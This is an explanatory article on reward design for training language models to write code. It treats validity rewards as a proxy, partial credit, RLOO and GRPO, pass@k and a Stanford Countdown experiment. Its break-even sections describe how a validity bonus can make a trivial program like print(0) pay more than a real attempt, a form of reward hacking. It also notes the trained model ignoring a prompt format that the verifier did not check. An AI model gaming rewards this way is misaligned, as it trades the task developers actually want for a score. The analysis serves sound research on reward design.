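# Rewarding program validity: when an easily checked proxy displaces the harder semantic goal

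## What is a validity reward, and how does it differ from the real goal?

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and an automatic checker (the verifier) gives each one a numerical score (the reward). Training then updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use this method to teach models to write programs, because a computer can check many properties of a program without human help.

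Program validity is the easiest of these properties to check. A program is valid if it parses, compiles or runs without error, regardless of what it computes. A validity reward is given for that property, but the developer wants the program to do what the task asked, which is the semantic objective. Validity is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of the real goal or alongside it. The worry is displacement, also known as crowding out, in which training pushes validity towards perfection while performance on the semantic objective falls, or ends lower than it would have without the extra reward.

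A puzzle from Countdown, a number game researchers use to test training methods, shows the difference. The task is to write one line of Python that uses 44, 19 and 35 once each and prints 98. The line `print(44 + 19 + 35` lacks a closing bracket, so Python cannot parse it and the program is invalid. The line `print(44 + 19 - 35)` is valid but prints 28, which is the wrong answer. The line `print(44 + 19 + 35)` is valid and prints 98. A reward for validity alone gives the last two lines the same score.

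### Why validity is cheap to check and correctness is not

Checking that a program parses takes one call to a parser, and parsers already exist for every programming language. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards for code, including a syntax reward that needed only this call, without running the program or having a reference solution. A reward based on running tests roughly doubled training time for two models that write from left to right. It made little difference for two diffusion models, which refine a whole passage step by step and are already slow. Running unknown code also requires a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful program can do no damage. Checking validity in the stronger sense of running without error therefore takes more work than parsing, but it still requires no knowledge of the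 right answer.

For the Countdown puzzle, a full check of correctness takes almost as little computation as a validity check. The verifier compares the output with 98 and confirms that the program used each number once. The second check is needed because `print(98)` would pass the first. Most programming tasks are harder to check. A sorting function, for example, has to work on every list, and nobody can test every list. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites Rice's theorem (1953), which says that every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property.

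Developers fall back on unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are also a proxy, since they can pass a wrong program (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative), and even a correct reading of the written instruction may differ from what the user meant. The usual test sets also contain few tests per task. MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks, has about three per task, compared with about 105 in an extended version. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), from the project that produced the extended version, reported that adding tests to HumanEval, another standard collection, exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had passed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that measured success fell by up to 19.3–28.9% when HumanEval's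 tests grew 80-fold.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much such holes matter in training by training one copy of a small model on the original MBPP tests and another on the extended ones. The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the extended tests rejected, and Zhang verified about 48% of these as real bugs. Yet the copy trained on the original tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind on unseen tasks. This result comes from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps, and it may not hold for larger models or longer runs. But it suggests that a decent set of tests, even with faults, can be a fairly close proxy for the real goal.

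Validity is much further from the real goal. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) gave competitive-programming problems to three open models. The best of them, DeepSeek-6.7B, wrote syntactically valid code 83.4% of the time and passed all the tests 14.3% of the time. For CodeLlama-7B, the figures were 48.9% and 7.6%. These are old, small models, and current ones do far better on such problems, but the results show how often code can parse without working.

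### Partial credit for wrong answers

A binary reward gives 1 for a fully correct output and 0 for anything else, so it rewards only what the developer wants. But a model that almost never succeeds almost never gets a reward. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and makes eight attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.99^8, or about 92%. A program with a missing bracket also gets the same score as a valid program with one small mistake.

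Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards so that a rare final reward becomes easier to learn from. Partial credit is one form of reward shaping, and it rewards a finished output that meets some of the requirements. A staged reward is partial credit that rises as the output passes successive checks. Sijwali and Saha use a staged reward, and the table applies it to five attempts at the Countdown puzzle, with "prints 98" as the only test.

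| Program | What happens | Binary reward | Staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print(44 + 19 + 35` | does not parse | 0 | 0 |
| `print(44 + 19 + x)` | parses, then crashes because `x` has no value | 0 | 0.2 |
| `44 + 19 + 35` | runs, prints nothing | 0 | 0.4 |
| `print(44 + 19 - 35)` | runs, prints 28 | 0 | 0.6 |
| `print(44 + 19 + 35)` | runs, prints 98 | 1 | 1 |

When a problem has several tests, how far the reward rises from 0.6 towards 1 depends on the share of them the program passes. The argument for this scale is that it distinguishes failures that a binary reward scores the same. Of the failures Sijwali and Saha logged, roughly 60% produced wrong output and 25% produced none, and many of these were near misses. They tested the scale only in a pilot with 20 problems per model, and the best variant passed at least one test on only one problem, so the pilot cannot show whether the scale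 helps.

The third program in the table computes the right value but doesn't print it, yet it earns less than the fourth, which gets the arithmetic wrong. This weakness arises because the stages follow the order in which a computer encounters errors, which doesn't always match how close a program is to a correct answer.

Designers differ considerably on how much a wrong program should earn. *RLPF* (2026), a method for training models to write fast code, assigns −0.05 when there is no program to extract, 0 when the program does not compile, 0.05 when it compiles but crashes and 0.10 when it runs but gives a wrong result. It separates these failures because early in training, on hard tasks, most attempts would otherwise get the same score. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) likewise describe feedback from running code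 as often sparse. They advise developers to treat intermediate signals as aids and keep them aligned with the outcome of the final tests. The theory of reward shaping addresses whether a particular bonus stays aligned in this way.

### How training turns rewards into behaviour

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Researchers call a model in this role a policy.

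1. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt. Each output is a rollout, and together they form a group.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward.
3. The training program computes an advantage for each rollout, which expresses how much better it scored than its group.
4. An update shifts the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

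The comparison in step 3 is there to reduce noise. If a problem is so easy that every answer scores well, a high score says little about any one of them. Two common methods make the comparison in slightly different ways. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) to language models:

RLOO advantage = own reward − mean reward of the other rollouts in the group

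GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

GRPO advantage = (own reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If one answer in a group of four is correct and the reward is binary, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under RLOO, the correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong one has 0 − 1/3 = −0.33. Under GRPO, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, which are in the same proportion. In general, the RLOO advantage is the distance from the group mean times G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. Apart from this constant factor, the formulas differ only in that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

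If all four rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all four succeed. The model learns nothing about the task from a group with equal rewards, however many rollouts it contains. GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero in these cases, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator, as in *OR Else* (2026), or set the advantages to zero, as in *ExTra* (2026). *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that GRPO learns only from prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The training system *DAPO* (2025) discards prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with prompts that have mixed results.

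Partial credit is another way to get a training signal when every program is wrong. The first four programs in the table are all wrong, so if they form a group, the binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from. The staged reward scores them 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives RLOO advantages of −0.40, −0.13, 0.13 and 0.40. The program that prints 28 has the largest advantage, so the update makes this wrong program more likely. The developer is betting that learning to write valid but wrong programs will help the model learn to write correct ones. If the bet fails, the model has not cheated in any ordinary sense, since it earned the reward as the developer defined it.

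Many training runs include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward, while *DeepSeekMath* puts it into the quantity that the update optimises. In both cases, a coefficient sets its strength. The penalty limits how far training can move the model towards either good or bad behaviour, and it still acts on groups whose rewards are all equal. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it has become less common in the training of reasoning models, where many developers switch it off entirely.

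### Success in one attempt and in many

A model that samples its answers may fail on the first attempt and succeed on the fifth. The standard measure of this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is single-attempt accuracy, while pass@k at large k measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve given many attempts. The two can differ widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported that their model Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

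One could estimate pass@k by drawing k samples per problem and looking for a success, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain no correct one. With 16 samples, 4 of them correct, and k = 2, it is 66/120, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.45. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.4375 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. When n equals k, their estimator is simply 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 if none did, so the noise returns.

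One policy can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@k when k is large. For example, on a test of two problems, policy A might solve each with probability 0.3, while policy B solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| pass@2 | 0.51 | 0.495 |
| pass@16 | about 0.997 | 0.50 |

B is better for a user who will see only one answer, but A is better from the second attempt on if something can pick out the correct answer among the failures. Chen and colleagues found that a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, worked better for larger k because it produced more varied samples. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

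### Displacement and diversity collapse

Training that turns policy A into policy B is an example of diversity collapse, in which probability concentrates on few outputs, pass@1 rises, and pass@k at large k falls. This differs from displacement because no proxy is involved. If the reward is binary and the verifier is perfect, the average reward equals pass@1, which rises from 0.30 under A to 0.45 under B. The reward matches the goal of a correct answer exactly, but coverage still falls because the average reward of single answers does not measure it.

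Displacement can also occur without any loss of variety. A model might go from 60% valid and 30% correct programs to 99% valid and 20% correct, while its wrong programs remain as varied as before. Displacement can even occur while accuracy rises. If accuracy rises from 30% to 40% with a validity reward but would have risen to 55% without it, the reward has lowered final accuracy by 15 points. Detecting this loss requires a second training run without the reward.

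Diversity collapse and displacement require different evidence. Comparing pass@k before and after training is enough to show diversity collapse. Showing displacement requires comparing runs with and without the proxy reward. It also requires deciding which measure of success is the goal, since a developer who samples many answers and tests them all may care more about pass@16 than pass@1. The two effects can also occur together, for instance if a validity bonus leads the model to rely on a few safe templates. In a small Countdown experiment that partly rewarded validity, pass@1 rose and pass@16 fell, which either effect could produce.

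## What happened when a small model was rewarded for writing valid programs?

The Countdown experiment was a final project by two students in CS 224R, Stanford University's deep reinforcement learning course. Their paper is dated 2025 in its header, but the stored copy is from June 2026. That fits the June 8, 2026 deadline for project reports on the course page, Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The project's mentor, listed in Stanford's *cs224r final projects*, was also on the 2026 staff.

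The students wanted a more informative training signal than a score for the final answer. Fluent reasoning can hide an arithmetic mistake, and that score doesn't show where the mistake occurred. If the model writes a short program instead, a verifier can check and reward each piece separately.

### The three models

Each problem gives three or four whole numbers and a target. The students compared three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with about half a billion parameters. The supervised model had learned by imitating worked solutions, which contain free-form reasoning followed by an arithmetic expression. The standard model started from the supervised model and was then trained with RLOO and rewarded for a correct final expression. The program-reward model had the same starting point and training settings as the standard model, but a different prompt and reward.

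Both RLOO runs lasted 100 iterations. In each iteration, the model attempted 128 problems 16 times each, producing 2,048 outputs. Both runs included a small KL penalty and a small entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more outputs.

The new prompt ruled out free-form reasoning and asked for a restricted Python-style program in which each line assigned the result of one operation to a variable and the last variable was named `answer`. The students also removed the opening words "Let me solve this step by step", which had started every answer in the standard run. Their verifier parsed the program, allowed only the four basic operations, computed the result and tracked which original numbers went into it.

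### How the reward scored a program

The verifier ran five checks, each worth 1 if the program passed and 0 if it failed, and combined them as follows:

R = 0.05 × format + 0.10 × parse + 0.15 × execution + 0.20 × number use + 0.50 × target

The format check tests for properly marked answer tags. The next two checks test whether every line parses and runs without error. The number-use check requires the program to use exactly the numbers given, and the target check requires it to follow that rule and produce the right result. Program validity is worth 0.30 in total, obeying the number rule adds 0.20, and a correct answer adds the remaining 0.50.

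The trained model wrote all three of these programs:

| Numbers | Target | Program | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44, 19, 35 | 98 | `a = (44 + 19) + 35` | 98, correct | 1.00 |
| 83, 78, 1, 39 | 82 | `a = (83 - 78) + 39 - 1` | 43, legal but wrong | 0.50 |
| 95, 11, 56 | 28 | `a = (56 - 11) + 95 - 9` | 131, illegal and wrong | 0.30 |

The second program uses each number once but combines them badly (83 − 78/39 + 1 would have worked). The third uses all three of its numbers but also subtracts a 9 that was not in the problem, although 95 − 56 − 11 gives 28.

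None of these programs follows the prompt. Each puts several operations on one line and calls its variable `a`, and the students report that training converged on this compact form. The verifier accepted it because it took only the value of the last assignment. Violating an instruction that the verifier did not enforce did not reduce the model's reward, and the students could not inspect the separate steps they had wanted to see because the programs combined them into a single expression.

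### Higher accuracy, lower coverage

The students tested each model on 50 problems that it had not seen in training and drew 16 samples per problem.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.338 | – | 0.80 |
| Standard RLOO | 0.551 | 0.665 | 0.78 |
| Program-reward RLOO | 0.613 | 0.663 | 0.72 |

The program-reward model was the most accurate on a single attempt, 6.1 percentage points ahead of the standard model. With two attempts the lead was gone. With sixteen, the program-reward model came last, solving 36 of the 50 problems at least once, compared with 39 for the standard model and 40 for the supervised model.

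Dividing pass@1 by pass@16 gives each model's average success rate on the problems it solved at least once. This rate was 42% for the supervised model, 71% for the standard model and 85% for the program-reward model. The program-reward model thus came closest to the earlier example's policy B, which gains almost nothing from further attempts.

The students also reported that the program-reward model passed the format, parsing and execution checks at a rate of 0.996, the number-use check at 0.930 and the target check at 0.613. These rates imply that, of the 800 test programs, about 490 were correct, 254 obeyed the number rule but missed the target, 53 ran but broke the number rule, and 3 were invalid. The average reward was 0.791, which is 0.209 below the maximum. Wrong results account for 0.194 of that gap and invalid programs for only 0.001, so by the end of training the model could gain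 almost no more reward by improving validity.

### The students' explanation

The students think the reward narrowed the range of programs the model writes. They argue that rewarding well-formed, runnable programs with legal numbers concentrated probability on a small set of structured templates. This makes the most likely answer more reliable, but sixteen samples then explore fewer ways of combining the numbers. They recommend the program reward where a user will see one answer, such as in tutoring, and suggest that standard RLOO may be better where a system can draw many samples and check them.

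In its discussion of wider consequences, the paper warns that training too hard on an easily checked proxy, here program validity, can displace the harder semantic objective. It adds that the loss of diversity at large k is already a hint of this. It describes displacement as the usual risk of reward shaping and does not claim to have demonstrated it.

The evidence for templates is also indirect. The students inferred the narrowing from the pass@k curves, which would look the same whether the model repeated one template or tried many different wrong programs on the problems it failed. Counting the distinct programs among the sixteen samples for each problem would show which happened. The students also note that they did not tune the entropy bonus extensively, so a stronger bonus might have kept more variety under the same reward.

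### Did the semantic objective lose ground?

If the goal is a correct answer on the first attempt, the results are evidence against displacement. Pass@1 rose from 0.338 to 0.613 while the model was rewarded partly for validity, finishing above the standard run's 0.551. The semantic objective ended lower only if the goal is coverage, at 0.72 against 0.78.

The reward also makes this a mild test, because half of it depends on reaching the target and another fifth on following the number rule, which is part of the task. A wrong program can earn at most half as much as a correct one. A break-even analysis can determine whether that margin is wide enough to keep correctness the more rewarding behaviour, but a reward with a larger share for validity would test the idea harder.

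Still, the higher pass@1 does not rule out displacement, because accuracy might have risen further without the proxy. Testing this would require a model that also writes programs but gets no reward for validity alone, and the students did not train one. Such a model might have scored 0.55 or 0.68 on the first attempt.

### How much of the gap could be chance?

The evidence for lost coverage is a difference of three problems out of 50. That evidence would be strongest if the program-reward model failed on three problems that the standard model solved, and the two models had the same result on all the others. Even then, if the models were equally good, each of the three problems would be equally likely to favour either one, so the chance of all three favouring the same model would be 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four.

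In *Diversity-Aware RLOO for Pass@k Reasoning in Countdown*, from the same course, Yang and Hansen trained the same base model with RLOO on the same kind of problem. Their baseline run rewarded only correct answers. Its pass@1 was 0.550, nearly the same as the standard model's here, but its pass@16 was 0.720, matching the program-reward model. Their setup differed in some ways, including groups of 8 rollouts instead of 16. Even so, their run had the same coverage as the program-reward model without any reward for validity, which casts doubt on the idea that the validity reward reduced coverage.

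Yang and Hansen also calculated standard errors, which measure how much a score would typically vary with a different set of 50 test problems. These were 0.064 for pass@16 and 0.059 for pass@1. The six-point loss in pass@16 is no larger than one standard error, and the six-point gain in pass@1 is about as large as one, so both could be noise. Comparing the two models problem by problem would be more precise, since both attempted the same test. Both RLOO models beat the supervised one by more than 20 points on pass@1, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

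Standard errors over problems leave out variation between training runs. Each RLOO model comes from a single seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and another seed would produce a somewhat different model. The students acknowledge this limitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, estimates how many seeds a comparison needs. With a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds, confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds for each method, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a 6-point gap would take about 11. The spread between seeds on Countdown may be larger or smaller than 0.05, and a single run isn't enough to calculate it.

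Scores can shift even without retraining, because the test involves random sampling. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed, and found that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. Its test sets were small, one with only 30 problems. The students' pass@1 varies less because it averages 16 attempts at each problem. But their pass@16 comes from only one set of 16 attempts per problem, so a single lucky sample on one problem raises it by 2 points.

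### What else changed between the two runs

Even if the gap appeared again with many seeds, the reward would be only one possible cause, because the students also changed the prompt. They write that the program run changed only the reward function, but elsewhere they describe the new prompt and the ban on free-form reasoning.

The ban matters because Countdown is a search problem. Given 74, 5, 20 and 88 and a target of 50, the standard model wrote out several failed attempts before it found (88 − 74) × 5 − 20. The program-reward model wrote a single line, so it could not try and reject combinations in writing. Any search had to happen inside the network before the model wrote the expression, or across separate samples.

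*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that this difference affects what reinforcement learning does to coverage. Qin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on Countdown problems with four numbers. One model learned from records of a complete search, including wrong turns, and the other learned only from correct solutions. They then trained both with GRPO. The solutions-only model improved to just over 40% on the first attempt, and the problems it newly solved on that attempt were ones it could previously solve within 64 samples. But it lost the ability to produce varied solutions, so drawing more samples became less effective. The model trained on search records improved at every computing budget tested.

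The program-reward model resembles the one that gave solutions directly, with the same pattern of better first attempts and weaker returns from more samples. Removing the written reasoning could therefore have produced the whole result, even if the validity reward had no effect. The comparison is imperfect because the models in that study had 17 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a larger budget gave the searching model a longer search, whereas the Stanford students drew more samples. Still, the comparison makes the prompt at least as plausible a cause as the reward.

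The supervised model's pass@16 of 0.80 comes from free-form answers, which it had been trained to write. The program run started from the same model but asked for programs, which the model had not practised writing. If the supervised model would have solved only 30 of the 50 problems with programs, then finishing at 36 would mean that training increased coverage. Without that starting score, we can't tell whether the program run lost coverage.

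The standard run also gave partial credit. The students call its reward binary, but their description of the setup includes 0.1 for an answer that is well formed but wrong. This was the default in the course. *cs224r-default-project-rloo* (ba144220, 2026), which describes another model trained for the course, lists scores of 1.0 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a correctly formatted but incorrect one and 0.0 for malformed output. The experiment therefore compares a small reward for form with a larger and more detailed one. A well-formed answer that obeyed the number rule but missed the target earned 0.1 in the standard run and 0.5 in the program run.

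This also reduced the incentive to be correct. Replacing such an answer with a correct one raised the reward by 0.9 in the standard run but only 0.5 in the program run. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not rescale rewards within a group, so the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, whose coefficients stayed the same, had more influence relative to the smaller reward difference. That should have helped preserve variety in the program run, so it does not explain the lower coverage, but a clean comparison would also remove this difference.

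Finally, the students' task description allows each number to be used at most once, but their program verifier requires exactly the given set. If the standard model could leave numbers out and the program-reward model could not, the program-reward model faced a harder test. The mismatch is probably just loose wording, since Yang and Hansen describe the course's verifier as requiring exactly the given numbers, but rescoring all the saved answers under one rule would remove the doubt.

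### The runs that would settle the matter

Separating the prompt from the reward takes four kinds of run, of which the students carried out two.

| Prompt | Reward | Result (pass@1, pass@16) |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | Correct answer, with 0.1 for format | 0.551, 0.78 |
| Program | Five-part reward | 0.613, 0.72 |
| Program | Correct answer, with 0.1 for format | Not run |
| Free-form reasoning | Five-part reward, applied to the final expression | Not run |

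The third run, in which the model writes programs and earns credit mainly for correct answers, is the most important. If its pass@16 also ends near 0.72, the change of prompt explains the loss and the validity reward does not. If it stays near 0.78, the five-part reward becomes the likely cause. Its pass@1 matters just as much, because a score above 0.613 would mean partial credit had held back single-attempt accuracy, a clear case of displacement, while a lower score would mean partial credit had helped.

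The fourth run applies the five-part reward to free-form answers instead of programs. The same five checks work there because an answer's final expression can also parse or fail to parse, and can use legal or illegal numbers. If the reward lowers coverage here too, the effect does not depend on the program format.

Isolating the effect of rewarding validity would require another run, because the five-part reward also gives 0.20 for obeying the number rule. This run would keep that 0.20 and drop the 0.30 for format, parsing and execution. A correct program should still receive 0.5 more than one that obeys the number rule but misses the target, to keep the comparison fair.

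Two other projects in the course changed only the reward on this game. In one, rewarding valid reasoning steps lowered pass@16 from 0.70 to 0.42. In the other, rewarding wrong answers that closely resembled a correct expression raised it from 0.73 to 0.77. Both projects compared single runs, but their results suggest that the effect of partial credit depends heavily on what is rewarded.

All of these comparisons would need several seeds for each kind of run, probably ten or more if the true gap is about six points. They would also need a larger test, since using 800 problems instead of 50 would reduce a standard error of 0.064 to 0.016. Drawing 64 or more samples per problem would make the estimate of pass@16 less noisy and show whether the program-reward model could no longer produce the missing solutions or just produced them less often.

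## When does a bonus for validity change which behaviour pays best?

We can answer part of this question without a training run, because the reward formula determines which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. They treated a task as a series of steps. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action and moves to a new state s'.

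Klassen (2016), in lecture slides, shows how a bonus can go wrong, using the example of a bicycle on a short road. Each step loses 1 point, except the last, which reaches the goal and earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal except the last, so a step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1. Riding forward and back again earns 1 point, and a bicycle that does this for long enough collects more than it would by riding to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whom Klassen quotes, had this problem in practice. They rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point.

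### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The solution that Ng and colleagues proposed is to give each state a number, called its potential Φ(s), and to pay the agent for changes in potential:

extra reward for a step = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. The lower it is, the less later rewards count. If there is no discounting (γ = 1) and the potential rises by 3 with each step along the road, a step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Riding forward and back therefore loses 2 points, the same as before the designer added a bonus.

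Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other form is safe for every task. Another bonus may still be safe for a particular task, but showing this requires further assumptions about the task.

The guarantee holds because almost all of the extra reward cancels. Over three steps without discounting, it adds up to

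(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the first and last. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general formula for a task that ends after N steps:

total with shaping = original total + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) can't affect the choice of policy because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. But the final potential Φ(s_N) can, since the agent's actions determine where it ends up. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states. One earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the second is better. With shaping, the first earns 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the worse end state pays more whenever γ is above about 0.1.

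Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, so that the last step subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a method that deliberately keeps a nonzero potential at the end, accepting a weaker guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

### Credit that a finished program keeps

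When a language model writes a program, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the episode ends when the program is finished. A designer could assign a higher potential to partial programs that look promising, for instance because every completed line parses. But if finished programs have zero potential, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt, so every program written for the same prompt receives the same total extra reward.

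Such a constant has no effect in the form of RLOO used for Countdown, because it shifts every total reward in a group equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. Potential-based shaping can help only if the training method assigns credit to separate steps within a program, so it can't replace partial credit here.

Partial credit changes the advantages because a valid but wrong program keeps its reward. In Grześ's formula, this means a final potential of, say, 0.2 for a valid program and 0 for an invalid one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that any potential remaining at the end not depend on the agent's actions. Credit for validity violates this condition because it depends entirely on what the model wrote, so the general guarantee does not cover it.

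The bonus may still be harmless, because Ng and colleagues allow for further assumptions about the task, and in programming we can assume that every correct program is also valid. A correct program therefore receives both the validity credit and the credit for correctness, and no wrong program can score higher. A model that could write a correct program every time would maximise its reward by doing so, with or without the bonus.

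Potential-based shaping gives a stronger guarantee than lasting credit for validity, which preserves only the best policy. As Klassen notes, potential-based shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so it also preserves the ranking of imperfect policies. A model that can't reliably write correct programs is limited to imperfect policies, and lasting credit can change which of those earns the most reward.

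### The break-even point

A simple calculation, original to this discussion and meant as an illustration, shows when this happens. Suppose a program earns 0.2 if it runs and 1 if it is correct. Since every correct program runs, this is the same as paying 0.2 for running and another 0.8 for being correct. If a serious attempt runs with probability v and is correct with probability ρ, its average reward is

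0.2v + 0.8ρ

The model could instead write a trivial program, such as `print(0)`, which always runs but does not solve the task. This earns 0.2 every time. The trivial program pays more when 0.2 is greater than 0.2v + 0.8ρ, which simplifies to

ρ < (1 − v)/4

If 80% of serious attempts run, for example, the break-even accuracy is 5%. A model that is correct less often than that would earn more by giving up. For any credit b between 0 and 1, the condition is ρ < b(1 − v)/(1 − b), which gives the following break-even accuracies:

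| Credit for running | 50% of attempts run | 80% run | 95% run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 5% |

Without partial credit for validity, a serious attempt has a higher expected reward than a trivial program as long as it has any chance of success. A validity bonus can reverse this. The risk is greatest when many serious attempts fail to run, which is also when developers are most likely to want the bonus. Once nearly every attempt runs, a trivial program has almost no advantage.

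The models that Sijwali and Saha tested fall on both sides of the line. If parsing alone earned 0.2, CodeLlama-7B, whose code parsed 48.9% of the time, would have a break-even accuracy of 12.8%. Its actual accuracy was 7.6%, so a trivial program would pay more. DeepSeek-6.7B would need only 4.2% and reached 14.3%. (Their own staged reward has more levels, so its break-even points would differ.)

These averages hide differences between problems. A model can write a trivial program for one prompt and make a serious attempt at another, so the comparison applies to each prompt separately. On a problem the model never solves, ρ is 0 and the trivial program earns more reward unless every serious attempt runs. Writing the trivial program for that problem doesn't reduce accuracy at first, but it removes the attempts that might eventually have produced a correct answer.

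The same formula applies when a model gives up only some of its accuracy. With a credit of 0.2, a model that loses one percentage point of accuracy still earns a higher average reward if it gains more than four points of validity. The model in the earlier example goes from 60% valid and 30% correct programs to 99% valid and 20% correct. With that credit, its average reward would barely change, from 0.360 to 0.358. With a credit of 0.25, it would rise from 0.375 to 0.398, even though the model had lost a third of its correct programs.

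### Applying it to Countdown

The five-part Countdown reward needs a slightly different calculation, because a program can earn half the maximum by running and using exactly the given numbers. Adding all the numbers together is a safe way to do this, although it usually misses the target. A serious attempt that runs earns 0.3, plus 0.2 if it obeys the number rule and 0.5 if it is also correct. If v now stands for the probability of obeying the number rule, the average reward for a serious attempt is

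0.3 + 0.2v + 0.5ρ

The safe program earns 0.5, so it earns more than an attempt when accuracy ρ < 0.4(1 − v). The trained model obeyed the number rule in 93% of its test programs (v = 0.93), which puts the break-even accuracy at 2.8%. Its accuracy was 61.3%, about 22 times as high. This assumes that every attempt runs, but counting the few that did not would raise the threshold only to about 3%.

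By the end of training, serious attempts received a much higher average reward than the safe program. The 14 test problems that the model never solved in 16 attempts could be exceptions. But even if the model had no chance of solving one of them and obeyed the number rule 93% of the time, a serious attempt would receive an average reward of 0.486, only 0.014 less than the safe program.

The threshold may have been higher early in training. If the model followed the number rule in only half of its first attempts, for example, it needed 20% accuracy for serious attempts to earn more reward. Even so, the final figures make it unlikely that the model was giving up correct answers for partial credit, though they do not rule out a smaller loss of accuracy.

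### When part of the job earns nothing

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the similar problem of how to pay a worker whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

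In their model, pay rises in proportion to measured performance, and the worker decides how to divide effort between tasks. In the simplest version, the worker cares only about total effort and will do a certain amount for a fixed wage. If one task is impossible to measure but the job is worthless without it, the best contract offers no performance bonus. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, would lead the worker to put all effort into that task and none into the essential one. The usual reason for avoiding performance pay is that workers dislike an uncertain income, but this result holds even if the worker doesn't mind one.

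A reward for validity alone resembles this case, since correctness is essential but unrewarded. The result does not directly apply to a reward that also covers correctness, because the developer can measure correctness, at least as well as the tests allow. The model would still apply to qualities the tests don't measure, such as whether other programmers can understand the code.

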